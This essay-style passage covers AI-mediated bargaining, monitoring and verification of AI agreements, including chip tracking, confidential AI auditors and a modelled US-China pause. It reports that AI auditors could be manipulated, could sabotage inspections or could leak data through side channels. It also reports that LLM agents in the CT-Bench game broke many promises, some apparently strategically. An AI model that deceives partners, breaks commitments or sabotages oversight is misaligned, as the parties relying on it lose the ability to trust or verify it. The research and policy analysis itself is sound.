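In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), University of Toronto economist Kevin Bryan expects a long delay. He assumes for the sake of argument that engineers can make an agent understand a task and try to do it. The agent must still work well among other agents, get information from people who may want to withhold it, and win the permission of partners, customers and regulators. For example, an agent buying a component for a car maker needs to know how much the part would speed up production,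 but a worker who fears a higher quota has reason to hide this. Managers whose careers depend on the purchase will try to influence the agent. Even if the agent negotiates a 20,000-page contract that covers every contingency, someone has to sign it, and it is unclear whether that person should be liable for terms that no human could read and understand.

Bryan compares agents to the petrol engine. A farmer in 1885 could have guessed that cars would make the trip to market easier. The tractor mattered far more, but it needed new ploughs, adjustable wheels, grain silos, mechanics and larger farms to be worthwhile. Bryan notes that thirty years later, the farmer would still have been waiting for many of the benefits.

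The delay matters for Alexander's argument because defecting usually takes less preparation than cooperating. One firm can flood an inbox or tell its AI agent to bluff without anyone else's agreement. A clean-air fee or a filter pact brings benefits only after many households and companies, and usually a court, have accepted the new way of doing business.

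## Checking that agreements are kept

A deal that AI delegates reach overnight is worth little if nobody can tell whether the parties are keeping it. Checking costs money and can expose secrets, so the parties need to know how much checking is enough. Suppose a party gains *G* by cheating, inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and it pays a penalty *F* if caught. The average penalty for cheating is then *p* × *F*, so cheating brings no gain on average as long as *p* × *F* is at least *G*.

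Better monitoring lets a group deter cheating with penalties that people can pay. On Alexander's lake, an owner who switches off the filter gains $299 a month. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine must be at least $2,990 to deter cheating. If they catch nine in ten, about $332 is enough. No farm on the lake earns more than $999 a month, so an owner could pay the smaller fine out of one month's income but might go bankrupt before paying the larger one.

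Monitoring also produces false accusations. If inspectors wrongly fine an honest owner with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *G*. With 10 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, the fine has to double to $5,980, and an honest owner pays an average of $299 a month in undeserved fines. With 90 per cent detection and the same false alarm rate, the fine is $352 and an honest owner loses about $18 a month. An AI system that reads every farm's electricity and water data continuously could plausibly move the lake from the first situation to the second, provided it catches more cheats without accusing more honest owners.

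AI can make cheating more likely to be detected, but it can't supply the will to punish, and detection without punishment deters nobody. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten and the group punishes only one in five of those, the chance of punishment is 18 per cent, and the fine needed to deter cheating rises from $332 to $1,661.

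### Why rivals resist inspection

Rivals often refuse monitoring even when it would be accurate and cheap. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) note that two states arming against each other could usually negotiate the same balance of power and save the money, yet states have hardly ever done so. They attribute this to monitoring, which has to make a state's weapons programme transparent enough to show compliance, but not so transparent that it endangers the state's security.

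An inspector who counts missiles at a base also learns where the base is, how it is guarded and perhaps what else it holds, all of which would help an attacker. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much, no acceptable agreement exists, however much both sides would save. Vaynman's seminar at the Belfer Center, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, was about how new technology affects this trade-off. Companies face a milder version of the problem. Electricity bills that would prove a farm on the lake was running its filter would also show competitors what the farm costs to run.

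Politics affects how much inspection rivals will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can lead to arms control because it makes a rival harder to predict. States that relied on informal understandings then sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive inspection. If she is right, better monitoring technology will not produce an agreement by itself, but it could make more agreements acceptable during such upheaval.

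The trade-off would ease if an inspector could learn whether a state was complying and nothing else. A human inspector can't forget what else she saw at a missile site, but software can, at least in principle, check compliance without revealing anything more if it uses cryptography like the zero-knowledge proofs that Krier wants for AI delegates. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its own secret data and give the other party the result, along with proof that the program ran correctly. China and the United States could use such methods to check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. The idea also has support in China, where Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers set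 during training) or its data.

### The confidential AI auditor

A fixed program can answer only questions that someone has already turned into code, such as whether a total exceeds a limit. Many agreements depend on questions that are harder to define precisely, such as whether a laboratory is working on a forbidden kind of weapon. A confidential AI auditor, which inspects one party's secret data and reports only agreed findings to the other, might answer these. Forethought has sketched how one could work.

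The two organisations hire the auditor together and write down the questions it may answer. The organisation under inspection opens all its data to the auditor, which forms hypotheses, weighs the evidence for each and asks for anything that seems to be missing. The auditor then writes a report for both sides, answering the agreed questions and assessing how complete its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes the data. On the lake, the question might be whether a particular farm ran its filter every day in March. The auditor would read the farm's power bills, repair invoices and staff messages, and the neighbours would learn the answer and how far to trust it, but not what the farm spends on feed.

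The weakest point is the data. An owner who wants to cheat can keep a second set of books, and AI makes it easy to forge bills or even a whole fictitious company, with years of emails between its employees. Cryptography doesn't solve this, because a proof that a program ran correctly on a file does not show that the file is true. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one and measuring how often they succeed. Records that the inspected party does not control would also help, such as the electricity company's copies of the farm's power bills. Dong favours tamper-evident logs of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. These logs are most useful if they start before anyone has a reason to lie.

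Information can also leak out through the auditor. Each yes-or-no answer gives away at most one bit, but twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one number from a million. A rival who may keep asking new questions could therefore learn exactly how many chips a laboratory owns, so both sides should fix the list of questions in advance. The machine might also keep a copy of the data, or send some of it out through a side channel, such as tiny variations in the timing of its messages. Forethought's more ambitious version would run on hardware that gives both sides reason to believe it runs the agreed program, stores nothing and sends out only its answers. As one starting point, Forethought suggests finding out whether two parties in a room with a computer can establish exactly what code it is running.

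Each side must also trust the auditor's judgement. If an American company trained the auditor, a Chinese laboratory could reasonably suspect a hidden bias. Reading the auditor's code would not settle this, because its behaviour depends on billions of trained numbers that nobody can simply read. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a similar system that would read AI companies' code and report only violations. Its makers would have to ensure that it was competent, that cleverly worded input could not make it ignore its instructions, and that it was not trying to sabotage the inspection. Outside inspectors would also have to know that every required review took place. Each side could supply its own auditor and call in human inspectors when the auditors disagreed. That would expose a bias in one auditor, but not a flaw that both shared.

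Forethought expects the really useful versions to need very high reliability and thinks that commercial incentives alone may not be enough to get them built. It suggests starting with tasks such as checking that a company in a lawsuit has withheld only legally privileged documents, or that a supplier's goods come from ethical sources. These are easier starting points than arms control because a company that deceives a court or a customer can be held accountable by a court, which has no such power over a state.

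### Finding the chips

An agreement to limit AI development would be a hard test for these methods, because the parties would be rivals and the stakes would be very high. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Safe AI Forum, draws lessons from past cooperation between the two countries and examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector might be able to confirm that a certain data centre trained no model above a certain size, but not that a country is developing AI responsibly. The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary. These categories fit methods that others have described in detail, such as resident inspectors, cryptographic proofs of what a training run did, and monitoring devices in data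 centres. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

Most verification proposals start with chips, because the largest AI models need so many of them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, either by controlling where the hardware goes or by building controls into it. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it considers would need purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres.

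*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, monitoring the chips in declared data centres and finding hidden chips. Tracking new chips looks manageable because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection.

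Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras in a declared data centre, along with devices that measure power use and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the work that the owner says the chips did and check that the results match. If doubts remained, the operator could switch the chips off, and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be enough to prevent violations at declared sites, but they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may well be harder to resolve.

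Hidden data centres are the main difficulty. Joshua Clymer (2025) built a classifier to find data centres in satellite images. It found every one in his sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need, but missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and the owners were presumably not trying to hide anything.

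Koopmanschap and Barten explain that cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from the outside, so larger ones are easier to detect. A building that holds 10,000 H100s can fit on about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are rare on American commercial buildings of that size. A building with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

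Sales records help to close the gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though often not to a particular building. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would then be unaccounted for. They conclude that if a state is hiding its chips, nobody can rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a cluster at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

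A cheat could hide a large cluster from satellites by splitting it into many small ones, but every site would still need people to build, power and guard it. If each of a hundred sites had an independent 1 per cent chance that an employee or a neighbour would expose it, the chance that at least one came to light would be 63 per cent. Informants may therefore matter more as data centres get smaller, although smaller sites also need fewer people, and so have fewer potential informants.

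The required precision depends on the limit the parties choose. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the computation used to train a model, and the strictest cap is a thousandth of the loosest. One draft treaty would monitor any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s, which is about 600 times smaller than anything Clymer's classifier could reliably find. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given capability, so a treaty meant to keep preventing that capability has to lower its limit over time. Each reduction adds smaller buildings to the search, and there are far more of them.

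### Can anyone verify software research?

Chips are only half of the problem, because better algorithms also improve AI and have no physical form to inspect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison overstates how well biological weapons are monitored, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. But some evidence supports Dasdan's claim about software. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in two major models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

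A training method that works on eight chips often fails on a hundred thousand, so its inventors have to test it at larger scales. Somebody then has to use it to train a large model. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of every training run on monitored clusters and look for methods that were unpublished before the agreement. Cheaters could still make discoveries in secret, but they could not use them on the largest machines without showing them to an inspector.

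The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on research, and he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. It could also let inspectors demand entry at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows this, though no state has ever invoked that power. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most companies and scientists obey the law, but he calls the figure speculative.

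Software research is therefore hard to verify at the stage of small experiments and easier once someone wants to use the results at scale. AI is making small experiments even harder to verify. As long as frontier research needs scarce experts, a secret project has to recruit people who might talk. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, which will not defect or reveal the project. Scher adds that governments could monitor AI researchers much more closely than would be acceptable with people, but this helps only with the AI systems that the monitors know about. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

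### A verified pause

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines many of these methods. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They let AI improve under joint supervision until it matches the best human experts in 2035, pause there, and resume in 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

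The two countries first take joint control of new chips by sending inspectors to the few factories that make them. Next they find the existing chips. The largest data centres are easy to find, and customer records lead to most of the others. Both countries then move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side may inspect. Alexander says the monitoring technology for these sites would take another year or two to develop. Research becomes public, so neither side can easily keep a breakthrough to itself.

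The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. This is more optimistic than public records justify, since Epoch AI has found the owners of 78 per cent and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 5 per cent to remain unaccounted for. But governments could demand records that Epoch AI cannot see. In today's terms, the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, enough for several large secret data centres. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a country training dangerous AI on its hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions, reports "substantial uncertainty" about how the group models covert projects.

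Alexander doesn't expect the arrangement to last. Arms treaties tend to collapse, and he cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026. Computers and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, no inspection regime will find every place where someone might do so. Under the plan, the two countries therefore use expert-level AI during the pause to work out how to make more powerful systems safe, and they aim to finish while the agreement can still be checked.

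### Why a pause gets harder to police

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how long such an agreement could hold. Gan models two countries that have both paused AI development, with one, the follower, six months behind the other, the leader. If the follower cheats by secretly resuming development, the leader has a limited response window, which is the time it has to act before the cheating becomes decisive. Gan sets this window equal to the time the follower needs to reach the point where the leader paused, minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

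The follower can catch up by doing its own research or by picking up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. In his calibration, diffusion closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. Research also speeds up as computing power grows, and both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. In the model, research runs twice as fast after a year, even though neither country has improved its AI. A follower that cheats in month 12 of the pause catches up in 8.61 months, and one that cheats in month 24 catches up in 5.74.

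To work out how that affects deterrence, Gan gives each country a payoff for every outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other gets ahead. The figures reflect the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. He sets that risk at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over keeping the pause. If its rival finds out in time, both race and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, a penalty of 2.2. By the same rule as on the lake, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent, to deter cheating.

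If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month, their chance of uncovering a violation within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *m* × *w* is 0.383. With a 12-month window, they must be able to uncover a violation in about 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the rate they need. The cost to each country is 27 × *m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or one discovery every 18 months. At that rate, inspectors need a window of at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

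| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying for it | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden on each country would outweigh the pause's value to it. The gap between the two countries has not changed since the first day, so a government that watched only the visible lead would get no warning.

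Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

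Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. This makes cooperation worth more and cheating less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. If monitoring cost half as much, the pact would hold until too little time remained before the planned restart for a cheat to catch up. AI could help most directly by making monitoring cheaper. This matters even more between near-equals, who cannot begin to cooperate at the original cost but can at half of it.

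Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the dates do not predict how long a real treaty would last. He had no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and several other inputs are the AI Futures Project's own judgements. He also assumes that falling behind a cheat is a disaster in itself. If only the first country to reach the most advanced AI wins, the follower gains little by cheating in this example, because the leader still gets there first even if it waits out all 36 months of the pause. This helps explain why the AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, while Gan's follower catches up within a year.

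The model's standard of deterrence is also weaker than most governments would want. At the 32 per cent threshold, a country that did cheat would succeed 68 per cent of the time. The threat works on a country that weighs the odds, because it expects to gain nothing by cheating, but it may not deter a leader who likes to gamble. For a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat within the first 12-month window, inspectors would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2 for an agreement worth 1.5.

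The penalty for cheating can also disappear, because a country that discovers cheating will carry out its threat to race only if it prefers racing to waiting. It does in the main example, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But when Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting. No amount of monitoring can then deter the follower from cheating until safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

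Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not what it reveals to a rival. This is the most important omission, and Coe and Vaynman consider it decisive. If inspection also caused each country a security loss of 0.3, a fifth of the value of cooperation, whether or not anyone cheated, the agreement would end around month 12 instead of month 18.9. A loss above 0.64 would prevent the agreement from starting. A confidential auditor that worked could therefore lengthen a pause in two ways, by reducing the resources that monitoring needs and by protecting each country's secrets. An auditor that leaked could be enough to make the agreement fail.

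The deadline exists only because compute keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips when they stopped improving their AI, a country that cheated in month 24 would need the same 12 months to catch up as one that cheated on the first day, and the agreement could last as long as the payoffs and the cost of monitoring stayed the same. A cap would require controlling new chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible today, but it would be expensive because the chips that speed up a secret project also serve ordinary customers. Plan A depends on compute growth. Alexander describes a citizens' dividend, tied to computing power, that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Plan A's five-year pause would last more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows, so the countries would have to cap their chips, make monitoring far cheaper, or be sure that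 almost none of the new chips could ever reach a secret project.

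## Making promises binding

Easy bargaining and reliable inspection can give two rivals the same picture of their situation, but they can still fail to make a deal that both want because one of them would break it later. Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth $20 trillion. Both know that A would win a war over it with probability 0.9 and that fighting would cost each side $1 trillion. Instead of fighting, they could roll a ten-sided die, with A taking the territory on nine faces and B on the tenth. Each would have the same chance of getting the territory as in a war and would save $1 trillion.

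But A can attack after losing the roll, and it would still win nine times out of ten. B's risk of losing the territory then rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99.

| Course of events | Expected value to A | Expected value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War at once | $17 trillion | $1 trillion |
| They roll, and both respect the result | $18 trillion | $2 trillion |
| They roll, and A attacks if it loses | $19.7 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

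B can work this out too, so it refuses to roll and fights, and each country ends up $1 trillion poorer than if both had honored the result of the roll. Paying B off fails for the same reason. B could give up the territory in return for $2 trillion, the value of its one chance in ten, but A could then come back and take the money. Both countries have all the information they need, but nothing makes A keep its word.

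In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) found two convincing reasons why states fail to reach a settlement that would spare them both the cost of fighting. One is private information that a state has reason to misrepresent. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan understood its military chances much better than Russia did. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its chances, and explaining the war plan to support them would have ruined it. A confidential auditor might have helped. The other reason is a commitment problem like A's, which no auditor can solve.

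Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes often cause wars, since states could always draw lots for them. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, because drawing lots or rolling a die works only if the loser accepts the result. If A and B could divide the territory, they would not need an enforcer. A would leave B alone if it held 90 per cent, worth $18 trillion, because it could expect only $17 trillion from a war for the whole.

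That division lasts only while the odds of winning a war stay the same. Suppose the territory yields $1 trillion a year, both countries value each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.3 today to 0.9 next year. If B fights now, it can expect $13 trillion. If B waits, A can offer it all of this year's income, but from next year A will be strong enough to leave it only 5 per cent. B's total would then be $1.95 trillion, so it attacks now. A binding promise to leave B 70 per cent of the income for ever would give B $14 trillion and A $6 trillion, which is $1 trillion more for each than war. A would gladly make that promise today, but if nothing bound A to it, A would have every reason to break it next year.

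Fearon considers such preventive wars more common than wars that begin because striking first is an advantage. He compares the second kind of war to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot build trust between them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, when its rivals might expect their odds of winning a war to collapse, and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war.

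### Promises by people in power

The economist Daron Acemoglu has described the same difficulty inside countries. A ruler and his subjects may fail to bargain their way out of a bad policy because neither side can bind itself to keep its promise. The political Coase theorem, which extends to politics Coase's argument that costless bargaining leads to the most valuable outcome, implies that they should succeed. Suppose a ruler's monopoly on imports earns him $10 million a year and costs the country's merchants $30 million. They could offer him $20 million a year to open the ports, and both sides would gain. But if the merchants pay first, he can close the ports again, and if he first gives up the power to close them, they can stop paying. The ports stay shut because no one enforces contracts against the sovereign.

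A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports this diagnosis. Groups reached better outcomes when participants had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some of them could do so and even when they had to redistribute political power first.

Krier answers Acemoglu by arguing that AI would make a government's bargains public and its conduct easier to audit. Delegates would post prices publicly, and software would track public spending and check for signs that an industry had captured its regulator. He thinks rulers will find it harder to steal things that have a recorded price.

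Deterring cheats on the lake took both a good chance of detection and a large enough penalty, and deterring rulers requires the same two things. Auditing raises the chance of detection, which matters a great deal to a minister who takes bribes, because he relies on secrecy and can be prosecuted. It matters much less to a government that seizes a factory by decree, because everybody already knows who did it. Deterrence then depends on whether voters, judges, investors or soldiers will punish the government. Public records would help them act together, since each could see that the others also knew about the breach. But a government that controls the auditing software, or no longer needs the people who might punish it, has little to fear from a clear record. Krier's answer is therefore strongest in countries where power is already divided.

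### Arbitration with the money already set aside

The main obstacle to enforcing agreements between private parties is usually cost, which AI can directly reduce. In a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) lists enforcement among the costs that AI is collapsing, along with finding partners and negotiating. If a dispute over a $2,000 repair takes $5,000 of legal work to settle, the contract is in practice unenforceable. Cheap arbitration would make it worth signing.

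Forethought has sketched a service in which an AI adjudicates contract disputes. The AI reads the contract when the parties sign it, tells them how it interprets each term and points out unclear ones. If they later disagree, it collects messages and transaction logs, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between the reasonable positions and publishes its reasoning. It then releases money the parties have already placed in escrow. A party that submits almost certainly forged evidence loses a little extra. Either side can pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review or a larger one to involve human auditors, and can finally go to court.

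Both parties have to trust that the adjudicator is neutral and that whoever holds the escrow will obey its rulings. Courts also have to accept those rulings, or the loser will sue. Forethought thinks basic versions are already possible but says that AI systems cannot yet weigh conflicting digital evidence about physical events. It therefore suggests starting with disputes that take place entirely online, where records are easier to authenticate.

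Escrow works only if the deposit is larger than the gain from cheating. On the lake, a $400 deposit from each owner would be enough if inspectors caught nine out of ten cheaters. For A to accept losing the die roll, the deposit would have to exceed $17 trillion and be held where A's army could not reach it.

### Contracts that run as code

A contract can also be a program that moves the money itself. The parties then need no adjudicator, but they have to trust that the program expresses what they agreed, that the computer will run it unaltered and that the information it receives is true. If a sensor wrongly reports that the water filter is running, for example, the program will pay out even though the water is dirty. The program can also act only on things it controls, such as an owner's deposit.

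*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such contracts help AI agents. Its test, CT-Bench, published in July, is a board game for two players, Red and Blue, on a four-by-four grid. Both start in one corner and try to reach the opposite corner, using up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. The start and the goal are green, and half of the other squares are red and half blue. Red has fourteen red chips, Blue has fourteen blue ones, and each has two green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six steps, so a pair can score at most 70 points each.

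In the main version, players could only promise to spend chips on some of each other's later steps, rather than swap chips immediately, and they could break those promises. The experiment used 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player could finish alone. On another 20, neither could, because each needed exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red could finish alone but Blue needed at least one of Red's chips.

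Six models each played against a copy of themselves. They were older or smaller than today's best: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two of Meta's Llama 4 models and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. In some games the players first had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract, which could take one of three forms:

- A squares contract in code listed which squares each player would pay for on the other's behalf. The game transferred the chips automatically, and a player who had promised a chip and run out scored zero.
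- A squares contract in plain language covered the same kind of deal but consisted only of the negotiation itself. An AI judge reread it every turn and decided whether it covered the move.
- A points contract in code promised the other player up to 20 of one's own points for finishing, and the game deducted them at the end.

| Contract | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both finished | Informal promises broken | One-sided boards where both did better than alone |
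|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Squares, in code | 89% | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| Squares, in plain language | 75% | 57% | 33% | 9% |
| Points, in code | 78% | 62% | 30% | 10% |

Only the squares contract in code clearly raised the joint score. Agents under it made 38 per cent fewer informal arrangements than agents without a contract, but they were no more honest, and still broke 29 per cent of the informal promises they did make. The models also differed from one another far more than any contract changed them.

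| Informal promises broken | No contract | Squares, in code | Squares, in plain language | Points, in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 11% | 7% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 17% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 39% | 49% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 47% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 94% | 94% | 87% | 86% |

These figures overstate deliberate cheating because they include promises that a player could not keep after running out of chips. Some of the broken promises were probably strategic, though. On a few boards both squares next to the goal had the same colour, and the player who owned that colour no longer needed its partner once its own route was secure. Without a contract, players in that position broke 30 per cent of their promises at those squares, compared with 21 per cent under a points contract, which gave them a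 stake in the other player's arrival. Their situation resembles A's in the year after it signs, when the balance of power has shifted but A is still bound by the same promise.

The plain-language contract did the most damage on boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players finished in 61 per cent of those games without a contract, 79 per cent with the coded one and 46 per cent with the plain-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 of the two each player needed, so the players still had to trade for the rest. Players with a plain-language contract proposed about half as many further deals as those with a coded one. When they turned a deal down, they cited the contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under the coded version. They seem to have believed that the vague agreement already settled the matter.

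On the boards where Red could manage alone, no model without a contract ever found a deal that left both players better off than playing alone. Such deals were possible. For example, if Red can score 70 alone and Blue is stuck at 0 because it lacks one red chip, Red can supply the chip in return for 15 points, leaving Red with 80 and Blue with 60. Coded squares contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and left Red's about the same, perhaps because the agents fell back on even splits, assigning each player the same number of squares in 49 per cent of these contracts. In 39 per cent of points contracts, by contrast, only one player was to receive anything.

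When Wyse and colleagues let players swap chips immediately, so that nobody had to trust a promise, both players beat their solo scores on 20 per cent of the one-sided boards even without a contract. Delay was therefore a large part of the problem. The experiment was limited in that most models played each board once per contract type, every player faced a copy of itself, and no pair met again. The most important limit for rival states is that the game itself enforced the contracts, so CT-Bench measures how much an enforcer helps parties who already have one.

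### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied how code could bind its owners without an enforcer. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. Each owner on the lake could submit a program that runs the filter if the other 999 programs are identical to it, and otherwise switches the filter off. If all thousand owners submit it, everyone filters and earns $700. An owner who submits something else to try to earn $999 causes all the other filters to stop and earns nothing. No owner gains by changing programs alone, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

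An arrangement that requires programs to match breaks easily, because one misplaced comma makes two programs different and one owner who refuses to join can bring it down. Programs could instead base their decisions on what the others would do. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an online essay from 2026, gives the example of an AI called Alice that demands everything if it can prove that its rival would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Such programs do not have to match, but each must be able to prove something about the other's behaviour.

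Each owner also has to trust that the program on display is the one that controls the pump, and that no second program can override it. This is hard with today's AI systems, because reading their code does not show how they will behave. Two parties could check that they were running identical models, but their private instructions might differ. Identical models also don't necessarily cooperate. Every model in CT-Bench faced its own copy, and the smaller Qwen model still broke 94 per cent of its promises. Tennenholtz's program secures cooperation by checking that its partner will cooperate too, and the Qwen model's choices did not depend on such a check.

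### Why a leading state struggles to bind itself

All these devices get harder to use as one party pulls ahead of the others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a case in which the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning the ability to get its way against every rival indefinitely. They note that such an advantage may not be technically possible. But rivals who feared for their survival might attack before the United States gained it, as B does when it expects the odds to turn against it, so the United States would benefit from a believable promise not to use the advantage against them.

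A promise backed by a penalty faces two problems. First, a penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and because power may change the people who hold it, so a rival could fully believe the current president and still doubt the promise.

A state cannot prove its good intentions by spending money. Patell and Guest show that an aggressive state would spend just as readily as a restrained one, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. The state must instead face a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word and that exceeds what an aggressive government would gain from domination. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated all the others would have less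 reason to care what other states thought.

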